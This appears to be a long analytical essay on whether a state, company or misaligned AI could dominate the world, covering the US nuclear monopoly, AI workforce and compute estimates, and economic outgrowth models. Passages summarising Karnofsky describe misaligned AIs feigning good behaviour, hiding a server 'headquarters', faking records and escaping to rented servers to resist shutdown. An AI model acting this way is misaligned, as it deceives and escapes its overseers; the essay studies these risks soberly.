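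Even the few bombs that existed were hard to use. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on Soviet behaviour during the monopoly, puts the number of aircraft able to carry them at 30 to 35 until mid-1948, and Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts only 22 in 1947. The aircraft had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. Late that year General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a simulated attack, and no crew succeeded. In 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have fallen more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy it.

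Secrecy made the planning worse. Battle describes a 1947 war plan, called Broiler, that would have dropped 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, because the Atomic Energy Commission would not tell them how many it had. In June 1948 it had barely 50. Bombers sent to some targets would not have had enough fuel to return. The Americans had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of their information on targets came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there.

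The United States was also weak on the ground in Europe. In March 1949 the Western powers could have gathered about ten divisions there, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. An official American policy paper of 1948 estimated that the Red Army could overrun all of continental Europe in about six months. American planners did not think atomic bombing alone would defeat the Soviet Union. They expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry over a long period and meanwhile raise a large army, much as in the Second World War. World domination would have required defeating the Soviet Union and then controlling everyone else too.

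The monopoly had some effect on Soviet policy. The chapter recounts how Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, pulled his troops out of Iran in 1946 and dropped his demands on Turkey. He still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, but when the Americans found a way around the blockade, he accepted defeat instead of starting a war. The chapter attributes part of this restraint to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that the bomb influenced Soviet decisions about Berlin. At most, it made Stalin more careful about expanding, without giving the United States control over what he did in the territory he already held.

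Whether capacity or will limited the United States depends partly on the year. With 13 bombs in 1947, even a ruthless American government could not have conquered the Soviet Union in the way its own planners thought necessary. But this weakness was partly a choice. After 1945 the government sent most of its soldiers home and cut military spending steeply. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion and Truman allowed about half, partly because he feared rearmament would provoke a war. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the two years after 1947, so a government set on conquest could probably have had more bombs earlier, despite technical trouble at the reactor that made the plutonium.

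Truman was willing to use the bomb in a war that somebody else started, but less willing to start one himself. He told his defence secretary that he would use it if necessary, and in September 1948 he approved a policy to that effect. Gentile writes that the idea of striking an enemy before it could attack was widespread in American military planning, but that it clashed with a strong national ideal of never striking first, so leaders were often cryptic about it.

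The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The United States then had fewer than half of the 400 bombs it had thought it needed, and its stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951. It was therefore limited mostly by capacity in the first years, and increasingly by unwillingness to use the bombs as the arsenal grew. A misaligned AI, or a small group with no scruples about mass killing, would not have that unwillingness, but it could still lack capacity if its advantage lay in a weapon that took years to manufacture.

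### Share and outcome

None of the powers in the table held more than half of world power by any broad measure, and none ruled the world. This fits the combined-power requirement but is weak evidence for it, because there is no state that did hold more than half to compare them with. The closest case is the United States in 1945, which produced more than all the other great powers combined but still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. This suggests that a majority of economic output isn't enough without a matching army and the will to use it.

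The United States also did not gain control of every other country after the Soviet Union collapsed. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2008 that the United States held so much of the world's power that other states could no longer constrain its security policy. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, thinks this claim was premature, citing Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea. Chase-Dunn and Zhai observe that there have always been countries that refused to do what the United States wanted.

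The record within single regions is less comforting, because some early systems of states ended up under one empire with no serious rival. Chase-Dunn and Inoue report that about half of the largest jumps in the size of states and cities were associated with "marcher states", which conquered the old centres of power from outside. The Mongols did this to China, which was far more populous. Such conquerors gained control of a region despite starting with a small share of its power. Many did not last, however. Chase-Dunn and Zhai note that empires that rose quickly usually didn't last long, which matters if only permanent domination counts.

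All of this is weak evidence about AI. The table includes only six different powers, and several of them never tried to rule the world. Even if all six had tried, each with an independent one-in-five chance of success, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that they all failed, so six failures can't show that success is very unlikely.

Rival states' technology was also too similar for one of them to overpower the rest. Harrison describes how the Germans met superior Soviet tanks in 1941 and built better ones by 1943, which forced Soviet designers to catch up again. The atomic bomb gave the United States a much bigger lead, but that lead lasted four years, and the bomb did nothing to speed up the rest of American industry. A state or company with AI far beyond anyone else's might be ahead in every kind of weapon at once, and in the research that produces the next ones.

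Human rulers also depended on soldiers to obey them and officials to collect taxes. And they died, which is partly why the Mongol Empire broke up among rival heirs. An AI that could copy itself might avoid these problems. But unlike a misaligned AI or most companies, every power in the table had land, an army and the loyalty of at least some of its people before it set out to dominate others.

Finally, these may be the wrong measures of power. The United States has a much larger share of AI compute than of world GDP. If compute turned out to decide conflicts, the American share of world power would be far above anything in the table, but it would be ordinary for a great power if factories and soldiers still decided them.

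## Whether AI numbers and speed could outweigh humanity

Compute might matter so much because its owner can use it to run AI workers. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this idea to argue that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined even if none of them were smarter than a person. The leading side in his argument is a huge population of misaligned AIs that cooperate with each other.

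### Karnofsky's argument

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training this AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

That would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could do highly paid jobs such as science, software engineering and financial trading, and they or their owners could use the earnings to rent more computers. They could also look for ways to run more copies on each computer, and the extra copies could help find more. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly grow to billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

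In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky compares AIs to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Such attackers would be dangerous even without superhuman insight. He says that nobody knows what a vastly superhuman mind could do, so he prefers an argument that doesn't depend on one.

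By headcount, the first few hundred million copies would not outweigh humanity. The argument needs the growth that follows.

### How many copies

The number of copies is the training compute divided by the compute that one copy uses in a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds:

copies = training compute ÷ (operations per second for one copy × 31.5 million)

Karnofsky's footnotes give his inputs, which he adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. That report forecast the arrival of transformative AI partly from comparisons with the human brain. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the AI and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy, which gives about 317 million copies. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would give only 317,000.

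Both inputs are uncertain. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy was ten times Karnofsky's figure. Her central forecast of the compute available in 2036, when he imagines this AI arriving, was a tenth of the compute in his training run. Those two values give about 3 million copies. Karnofsky points out that her central estimates as a whole would give more copies than his, because they imply a later and much larger training run. For a given amount of compute per copy, the more compute it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies its developer could run when training ended.

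The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continues, a run of 10³⁰ operations would happen around 2030, six years before Karnofsky's date.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The estimate is 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on short requests, but only 500 million on long ones, where the model has to take 128,000 tokens into account. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 570 million copies on short requests or 14 million on long ones. Dividing the chips' peak speed by the number of copies shows that each copy takes up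 hardware capable of 7 × 10¹³ operations a second on short requests and 3 × 10¹⁵ on long ones. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is therefore reasonable for short tasks but much too low for long ones, such as big software projects. An AI as able as a good remote worker might also need more computing power than Kimi K2.6.

The table shows how many copies could run under Karnofsky's and Cotra's estimates of the computing power each copy needs. The last two rows count chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

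| Compute | Copies at 10¹⁴ operations a second | Copies at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run (10³⁰ operations) | 317 million for a year | 32 million |
| A run of 10²⁷ operations | 317,000 for a year | 32,000 |
| Grok 4's training run (5 × 10²⁶) | 158,000 for a year | 16,000 |
| All chips OpenAI used, end of 2025 (1.74 million H100s) | 35 million at any time | 3.5 million |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (20 million H100s) | 400 million at any time | 40 million |

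Karnofsky's formula now underestimates how many AI copies a developer could run, because a developer has far more compute than one training run uses. OpenAI's chips could run over 200 times as many copies as the Grok 4 row shows. But the chip rows are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every chip ran copies at full speed and did nothing else. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers.

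Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the hardware that ships from 2025 through 2027. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Since these agents would work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 3 to 14% of the world's working-age population. With models that need less computing power, the nearly two billion agents mentioned earlier would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, more than the world's working-age population. By this estimate, AI labour on the scale Karnofsky imagined for 2036 could exist by about 2028, although it would be spread over many owners and much of it would be less able than he assumed.

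Karnofsky counts AI copies rather than the hours they could work, which understates what they could do. If 317 million copies worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. If the AIs' own hardware grew that fast, they would match the hours of 5 billion workers, roughly the world's working-age population, after about a year, and would outnumber those workers after a little over two years.

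### Who has the compute

This section has so far treated all the world's chips as one pool. That matches Karnofsky's assumption that AIs everywhere would cooperate. But if the leader is a company or a state, the AI copies its rivals can run count as part of the combined opposition.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped AI developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100s' worth of compute was running worldwide at that time. This is somewhat less than the total sold, because new chips take months to install.

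| Developer | Compute, in H100s | Likely range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

If OpenAI had been the leader, the rest of the world could have run about eight AI copies for every one OpenAI ran, assuming equally efficient models. A company in that position could win by numbers only if most of the others stayed out of the conflict or had much worse models.

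The shares are changing, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that have a fifth of the world's compute and expand it a third faster than the world as a whole. They would have about two-fifths after two and a half years and four-fifths after five. Epoch AI doubts that the companies can keep up their pace for that long. The AI industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres, and once the top developers use most of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth would require this spending to more than double every year.

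The United States has 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so it could run about 2.6 AI copies for every one that all other countries combined could run. Counting only AI workers, it would meet the combined-power requirement today if the companies using the chips cooperated. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

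### What extra workers and faster workers can do

Having many copies of an AI helps most with work they can divide, such as looking for flaws in software, where thousands of copies can each examine a different program. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At that price, a million dollars would buy about a thousand attacks.

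Other work doesn't divide so well. Suppose a research project would take one person 100 days: 80 days of thinking that others could share, 10 days of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 10 days of waiting for physical tests. A huge number of copies at human speed could finish it in just over 20 days. If the copies also thought ten times as fast, they would need about 11 days. More copies or faster thinking could never bring the total below 10 days unless the copies found a way to do without the tests.

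Speed also lets a leader act before its opponents respond. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 1,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as people talk. If officials took six hours to gather for an emergency meeting, each copy could write more than half a million words before it began. Much of that would be intermediate reasoning rather than finished plans, but the officials would still be far behind. Rival AI systems would be just as quick, so this advantage disappears against opponents who let their own AIs respond without waiting for human approval. A leader also has to trade some speed for numbers, because a rack of chips runs each copy more slowly when it serves more of them at once.

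Neither numbers nor speed provides factories, raw materials or territory. Karnofsky replies that AIs could get physical power indirectly. They could operate robots and military equipment remotely, and companies and armies might already have put AIs in charge of large numbers of cars, drones and aircraft. AIs might also get people to manufacture robots with hidden controls. These routes are possible, but most depend on what people have already built and handed over. An AI that took over a world with few robots would have to keep human workers on its side, or frightened, for years. In the interview, Karnofsky expects the biggest jumps over months or years to come in the parts of science and technology with the fewest bottlenecks.

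The same limits apply to the growth of the AI population. Li and Bye base their estimate on supplies of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and note that data centre construction could delay the hardware further. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is very fast for heavy industry, but it gives opponents time to notice the growth.

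Better software could raise the number of copies much faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, and prices may have fallen more than the compute required. But if an AI could cut the compute it needs by even a factor of nine, it could run nine times as many copies on the same chips.

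How much the physical limits matter depends on the leading AI's goal. An AI trying only to cripple its opponents could do a lot of damage with software attacks or a biological weapon, neither of which requires much industry. Ruling the world, or running it without people, would require far more.

### Switching off the servers

AIs need electricity and computers, which people can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder but doesn't find it very reassuring. He gives his reasons in an appendix he calls speculative.

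In his main scenario, companies put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People could attack or shut down the places where most servers are, so the AIs first look for a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might use security holes in a company's systems to fake its records, so that the company believed its servers were doing ordinary work. The headquarters could then grow until it had enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

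Karnofsky also considers a world that allows only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because there would be plenty of spare hardware and little competition for it. An escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then earn money to rent more servers. To an outsider, this might look like a small financial firm renting computers for its trading.

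The size of the AI population that could hide in this way depends on how much power and hardware each agent needs. AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chips ran 61,400 agents per megawatt on this test, or 57.5 per chip. At that rate, a million agents would need about 16 megawatts and 17,400 chips. The chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the site could pass for an ordinary data centre. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would need over five gigawatts, about as much as five of today's largest AI data centres. An AI population of that size could hide only inside data centres that people believed they controlled. A more capable model would probably need more power per copy.

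Who could cut off the computing power behind a takeover attempt depends on who is making it. The five largest American owners of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies could therefore switch off most of the hardware available to a misaligned AI, if they knew what was happening. They would lose a lot of business if they did, and some customers might not be able to function without the servers. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so if either of them tried to take over the world, its suppliers could cut it off. Nobody could do that to the American government on its own territory. Foreign opponents would have to sabotage or bomb the data centres, or stop selling the United States the parts for new ones.

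Karnofsky's replies show that shutdown might fail, but they depend on the AIs staying hidden until they have somewhere safe to run. Shutdown is most useful early, while the AIs own little property and the economy can still function without them.

### Whether the copies would be as good as people

Several hundred million copies of one model would share its weaknesses and be poor at checking each other's work. Suppose 11 reviewers vote on whether a plan is sound, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

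The leader could reduce this problem by training several different models or giving its copies different information and instructions. Copies are also easier to repair, because a developer that fixes a flaw in one can update all the others. But the developer can fix only the flaws it knows about, and an opponent who found one first might disable much of the leader's workforce in a single attack.

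Karnofsky's argument also assumes that each copy is as capable as a skilled person. Li and Bye point out that the quality of current agents' work varies, and they compare agents with employees only by hours worked. If half of the agents' work were useless, agents working as many hours as 700 million employees would do only as much useful work as 350 million.

This objection doesn't apply equally to all work, since AI already contributes to original research in some fields. According to Epoch AI, 6% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

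Extra copies of an AI help less with open-ended work, where results are hard to judge, because a million attempts are only useful if somebody can tell which one is best. A mathematician can check a proof, and an attack on a browser either works or doesn't, so extra copies already help with both. A plan for defeating a coalition of governments is much harder to test in advance, so an AI with poor judgement could produce a million plans and still choose a bad one.

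## Outgrowing the rest of the world economically

A leader with enough AI workers might become stronger than everyone else combined without fighting anyone. If its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, it could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He mainly has a state in mind, probably the United States or China, but he also considers alliances and single companies.

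### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, most economies have grown roughly exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage each year. If one economy produces 60 units a year, another produces 40, and both grow by 3% a year, they will produce about 146 and 97 units a year after 30 years. The larger one has added more, but it still produces 60% of the total.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that people do now. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He models this kind of growth with the equation

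Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The equation solves dY/dt = k·Y², so an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, and doubling output doubles the growth rate. The table shows two separate economies that start at 60 and 40 units of output, with k set at 0.0005 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Other's output | Other's growth rate | Leader's share |
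|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. Four months after the last row, the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible. Real growth would slow as it ran into limits on energy, materials or technology, so the equation can only apply before then. Davidson thinks the leader could reach over 99% of output if economies doubled every couple of years. Davidson also thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible.

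The smaller economy in the table follows the same path as the leader, 16 years and eight months behind. Because growth speeds up along that path, the gap in size between the two economies widens even though the lag stays the same. The blog ChatGDP compares this to the Tour de France, where a rider who is a fixed number of seconds behind falls further back in metres when the race goes downhill. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the new technology eventually reached Mali.

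History also gives some support to the idea that growth can speed up as an economy gets larger. In an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson says world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady since. AI workers could restart the loop, because a country could make more of them whenever it had the money. But estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough, so they are weak evidence for any particular equation for growth.

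### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States has about 25% of world output at market exchange rates. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world while other countries kept trading among themselves, they would grow faster than it did. With the same k as before, the American share would fall to 10% in 20 years.

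A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, the same threshold as in Niou and colleagues' model of states fighting over resources. Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share from 25% by bargaining, because a threat to stop trading is weak when the country making it would suffer most.

The threshold assumes that the other countries trade with each other. If a leader with 25 units and six rivals with 12.5 each were all isolated, the leader would at first grow twice as fast as any rival and would have 60% of world output after 70 years. If the six rivals traded freely with each other, the leader would fall behind. A leader with less than half of world output would therefore have a lot to gain from trade barriers between its rivals.

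No country now produces half of world output, but Davidson thinks a lead in AI could enable one to do so. He compares this with Britain, whose share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, to eight to three, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

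The comparison with Britain shows that a new technology can greatly change a country's share of world output, but it only weakly supports these numbers. Britain's rise took four centuries and required growing only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. Britain also never came near half of world output, and a country with a 1% share has much more room to multiply it than a country with 25%.

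An alliance might outgrow the rest of the world more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already have just over half of world output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, they have well short of half. The American share is only about 15% on that measure, and the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the European Union's at 14%.

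### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The United States could not produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and rediscovering how to make those machines would take a long time. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very costly, but he doesn't think it would stop a leader from outgrowing the rest. If it cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%.

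The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate a deal that preserved its advantage, or it could replace foreign suppliers gradually. Davidson argues that the loss from a break would seem small to a country growing very fast. An economy that shrank to a third of its size but kept doubling every year would recover in about 19 months.

This reply depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 but the others lost only a third of their 40, the leader would have 43% of the total and fall below the threshold. The others would have good reason to bring this about by withholding whatever the leader found hardest to replace.

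### Copying

Davidson worries most about the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. If copying were instant and complete, both economies in the table would grow at the same rate, set by their combined output, and the leader's share would stay at 60% however fast they grew.

AI has been easy to copy so far. Davidson notes that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Competitors can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and can reverse-engineer chips and robots. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft estimate from late 2025 that the best Israeli model was only 11 months behind the American frontier, with five other countries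 in between.

A government could try to stop the copying, but its own companies would have a financial reason to undermine the effort. An American AI company would make more money by selling its services to German factories than by refusing, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Those factories would then build advanced robots, which would build the next generation in Germany. American companies might still collect most of the profit if few of them competed for the business. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that only 19% of traffic to ChatGPT, the most popular American AI product, comes from the United States.

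Even countries with access to AI may not use it in production. ChatGDP gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves an employer money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses money in Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Poor countries may therefore fall behind even if nobody tries to hold them back. This is much less of a problem for Germany, Japan or China, the countries a leader would need to worry about.

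Davidson sees two ways a leader might make the large, coordinated effort needed to block copying. A small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AIs to control the government and the economy. Or an American-led alliance could try to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on existing export controls on AI chips. He thinks the second is more likely. But if the alliance included Germany and Japan, the United States alone would not dominate any of its members.

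### The precedent

If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a trading bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of those 26 to the other 12. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why members might join the bloc anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, since no smaller group inside it would have a similar cause to unite around. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

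The answer about government doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no common government. An alliance would have to rely on ideology or promises, and democracies have often competed hard with each other over trade.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously, unless it ran out of materials first. Davidson argues that a leader could use a temporary advantage to claim most of the solar system's resources, which nobody owns now.

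It is unclear whether expanding into space would help a leading country get further ahead. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, especially if other countries understood what was at stake. It would do better if the first to arrive could take almost everything, but Davidson leaves open whether this is the case.

Claiming resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output because its technology was ahead. Once technology approached its limits, other countries would catch up and the lead would shrink. But if the country had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. This matters for definitions of domination that require it to last.

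### A single company

Davidson thinks a company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. Then, before a competitor caught up, it would have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else owned.

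The world has roughly $400 trillion of such capital. To exceed that in nine months, starting from $1 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson thought this unlikely and expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work. *The industrial explosion* also argues that with today's physical technology and fully automated mental work, robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Damon Binder gets about the same figure in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. At that speed, the company would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion and match the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything.

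Davidson later added that he had started his analysis at too early a point. The company's AI would keep improving after it first matched people, so faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. It would also be easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that helped its competitors. But the company's government would have strong reasons to step in. A misaligned AI that secretly controlled such a company could try the same strategy, and would face the same obstacles as long as it depended on the company's legal rights.

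### Kokotajlo's case for a head start

The half-of-output threshold assumes that everyone gets the new technology at the same time, and so has the same k in the equation. If the leader's k is higher, it can start with less than half of world output and still outgrow the rest. With 25% of world output, its k would have to be more than three times everyone else's, and with 5%, more than 19 times.

Commenting on Davidson's post, Kokotajlo argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead when AI was rapidly improving itself, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. If the leader made progress 100 times as fast as people do now, a foreign engineer who took six months to take apart and copy its latest product would end up with something that was, in effect, 50 years out of date. Spying would also be harder, because AIs would have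 replaced the people who know the secrets.

Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up along with inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if their AI were nearly as good, but he expects a six-month lag to leave their AI far behind. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the foreign engineers would go without comparable AI. Kokotajlo conceded that his Israeli example failed if the United States had over ten times as much compute, because it would quickly catch up.

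Kokotajlo also thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world alone, by selling software and other products and spending the income on materials and robots. Davidson replied that companies with something essential to sell could demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the leader's competitor instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or go to its suppliers, but Davidson thought that rebuilding what ASML had would still take many months. Davidson ended up finding the company scenario more plausible than before, but would still bet against it.

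The publicly known gap between leading developers is now small, so Kokotajlo's scenario requires either a hidden lead or a period in which a small gap suddenly gives a much larger advantage.

### Whether growth would speed up at all

Most economists don't expect anything like the growth in Davidson's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, who expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. They put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, and even in that scenario their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%. If the United States grew at 3.5% and everyone else at 2.5%, the American share of world output would take more than a century to rise from 25% to 50%.

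The economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and factories take years to build. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their estimates of how likely rapid AI progress is may already be out of date. Their doubts about growth are harder to dismiss, because the economists had them even when they assumed rapid progress.

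Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more exact reason for doubt. In their model, production consists of many tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest ones limit total output. In a simple case with two tasks, output is 1 / (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task done. If both are 10, output is 5. If AI makes the first task unlimited, output rises only to 10. If automation continues much as in the past, the model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060.

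Other models are less reassuring. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth explodes within six years when software research is fully automated and only 5% of other research is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions a common assumption in such models, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, but still calls an explosion likely.

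These results mostly differ on how soon the last human tasks will disappear, so they conflict less than they seem to. The survey is harder to reconcile with them. Its rapid scenario included robots able to do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people, which is close to the full automation that Trammell and Korinek study. The economists may have expected businesses to be slow to use such robots, or may have been reluctant to forecast something unprecedented.

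### From output to domination

Davidson calls his post speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively. He thinks the country leading in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output, but he is unsure whether copying by other countries would stop it, or an alliance it led, from reaching 90%.

He also deliberately leaves out war. In the table, the leader needs 20 years to go from 60% to 69%, and others may intervene before the shares shift much further. A faster explosion would give them less time.

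Even a very large economy doesn't guarantee control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop the technology to disable those weapons. That may be right about a leader with 99% of world output, but a leader that had just passed half would first have to get through years in which its rivals' nuclear weapons still worked.

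## Whether states unite against the strongest power

A leader that needs years to outgrow its rivals gives them time to unite against it. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states do this. The leader in their work is always a state, usually one with a large army, so their findings apply more directly to a country that led in AI than to a company or a misaligned AI.

### Power and threat

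The usual starting point is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states, so each has to ensure its own survival. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others cannot be sure how it will use its strength, so they arm themselves or look for allies. States that fail to do this tend to lose wars or territory. The others learn from this and copy the weapons and institutions of the most successful states. Power therefore tends towards a rough balance, even if no government wants one. Waltz compared this to a market, where firms that each seek more profit drive prices down without meaning to.

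Waltz thought balance-of-power theory held everywhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote his claim that "hegemony leads to balance" and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". They define hegemony as one state's control over the foreign policies of others. They add that, on Waltz's reasoning, weaker states should copy the leader more as hegemony becomes more likely. A government that fell behind in AI would then try harder to reproduce the leading systems as the leader pulled away. Such copying would be a form of internal balancing.

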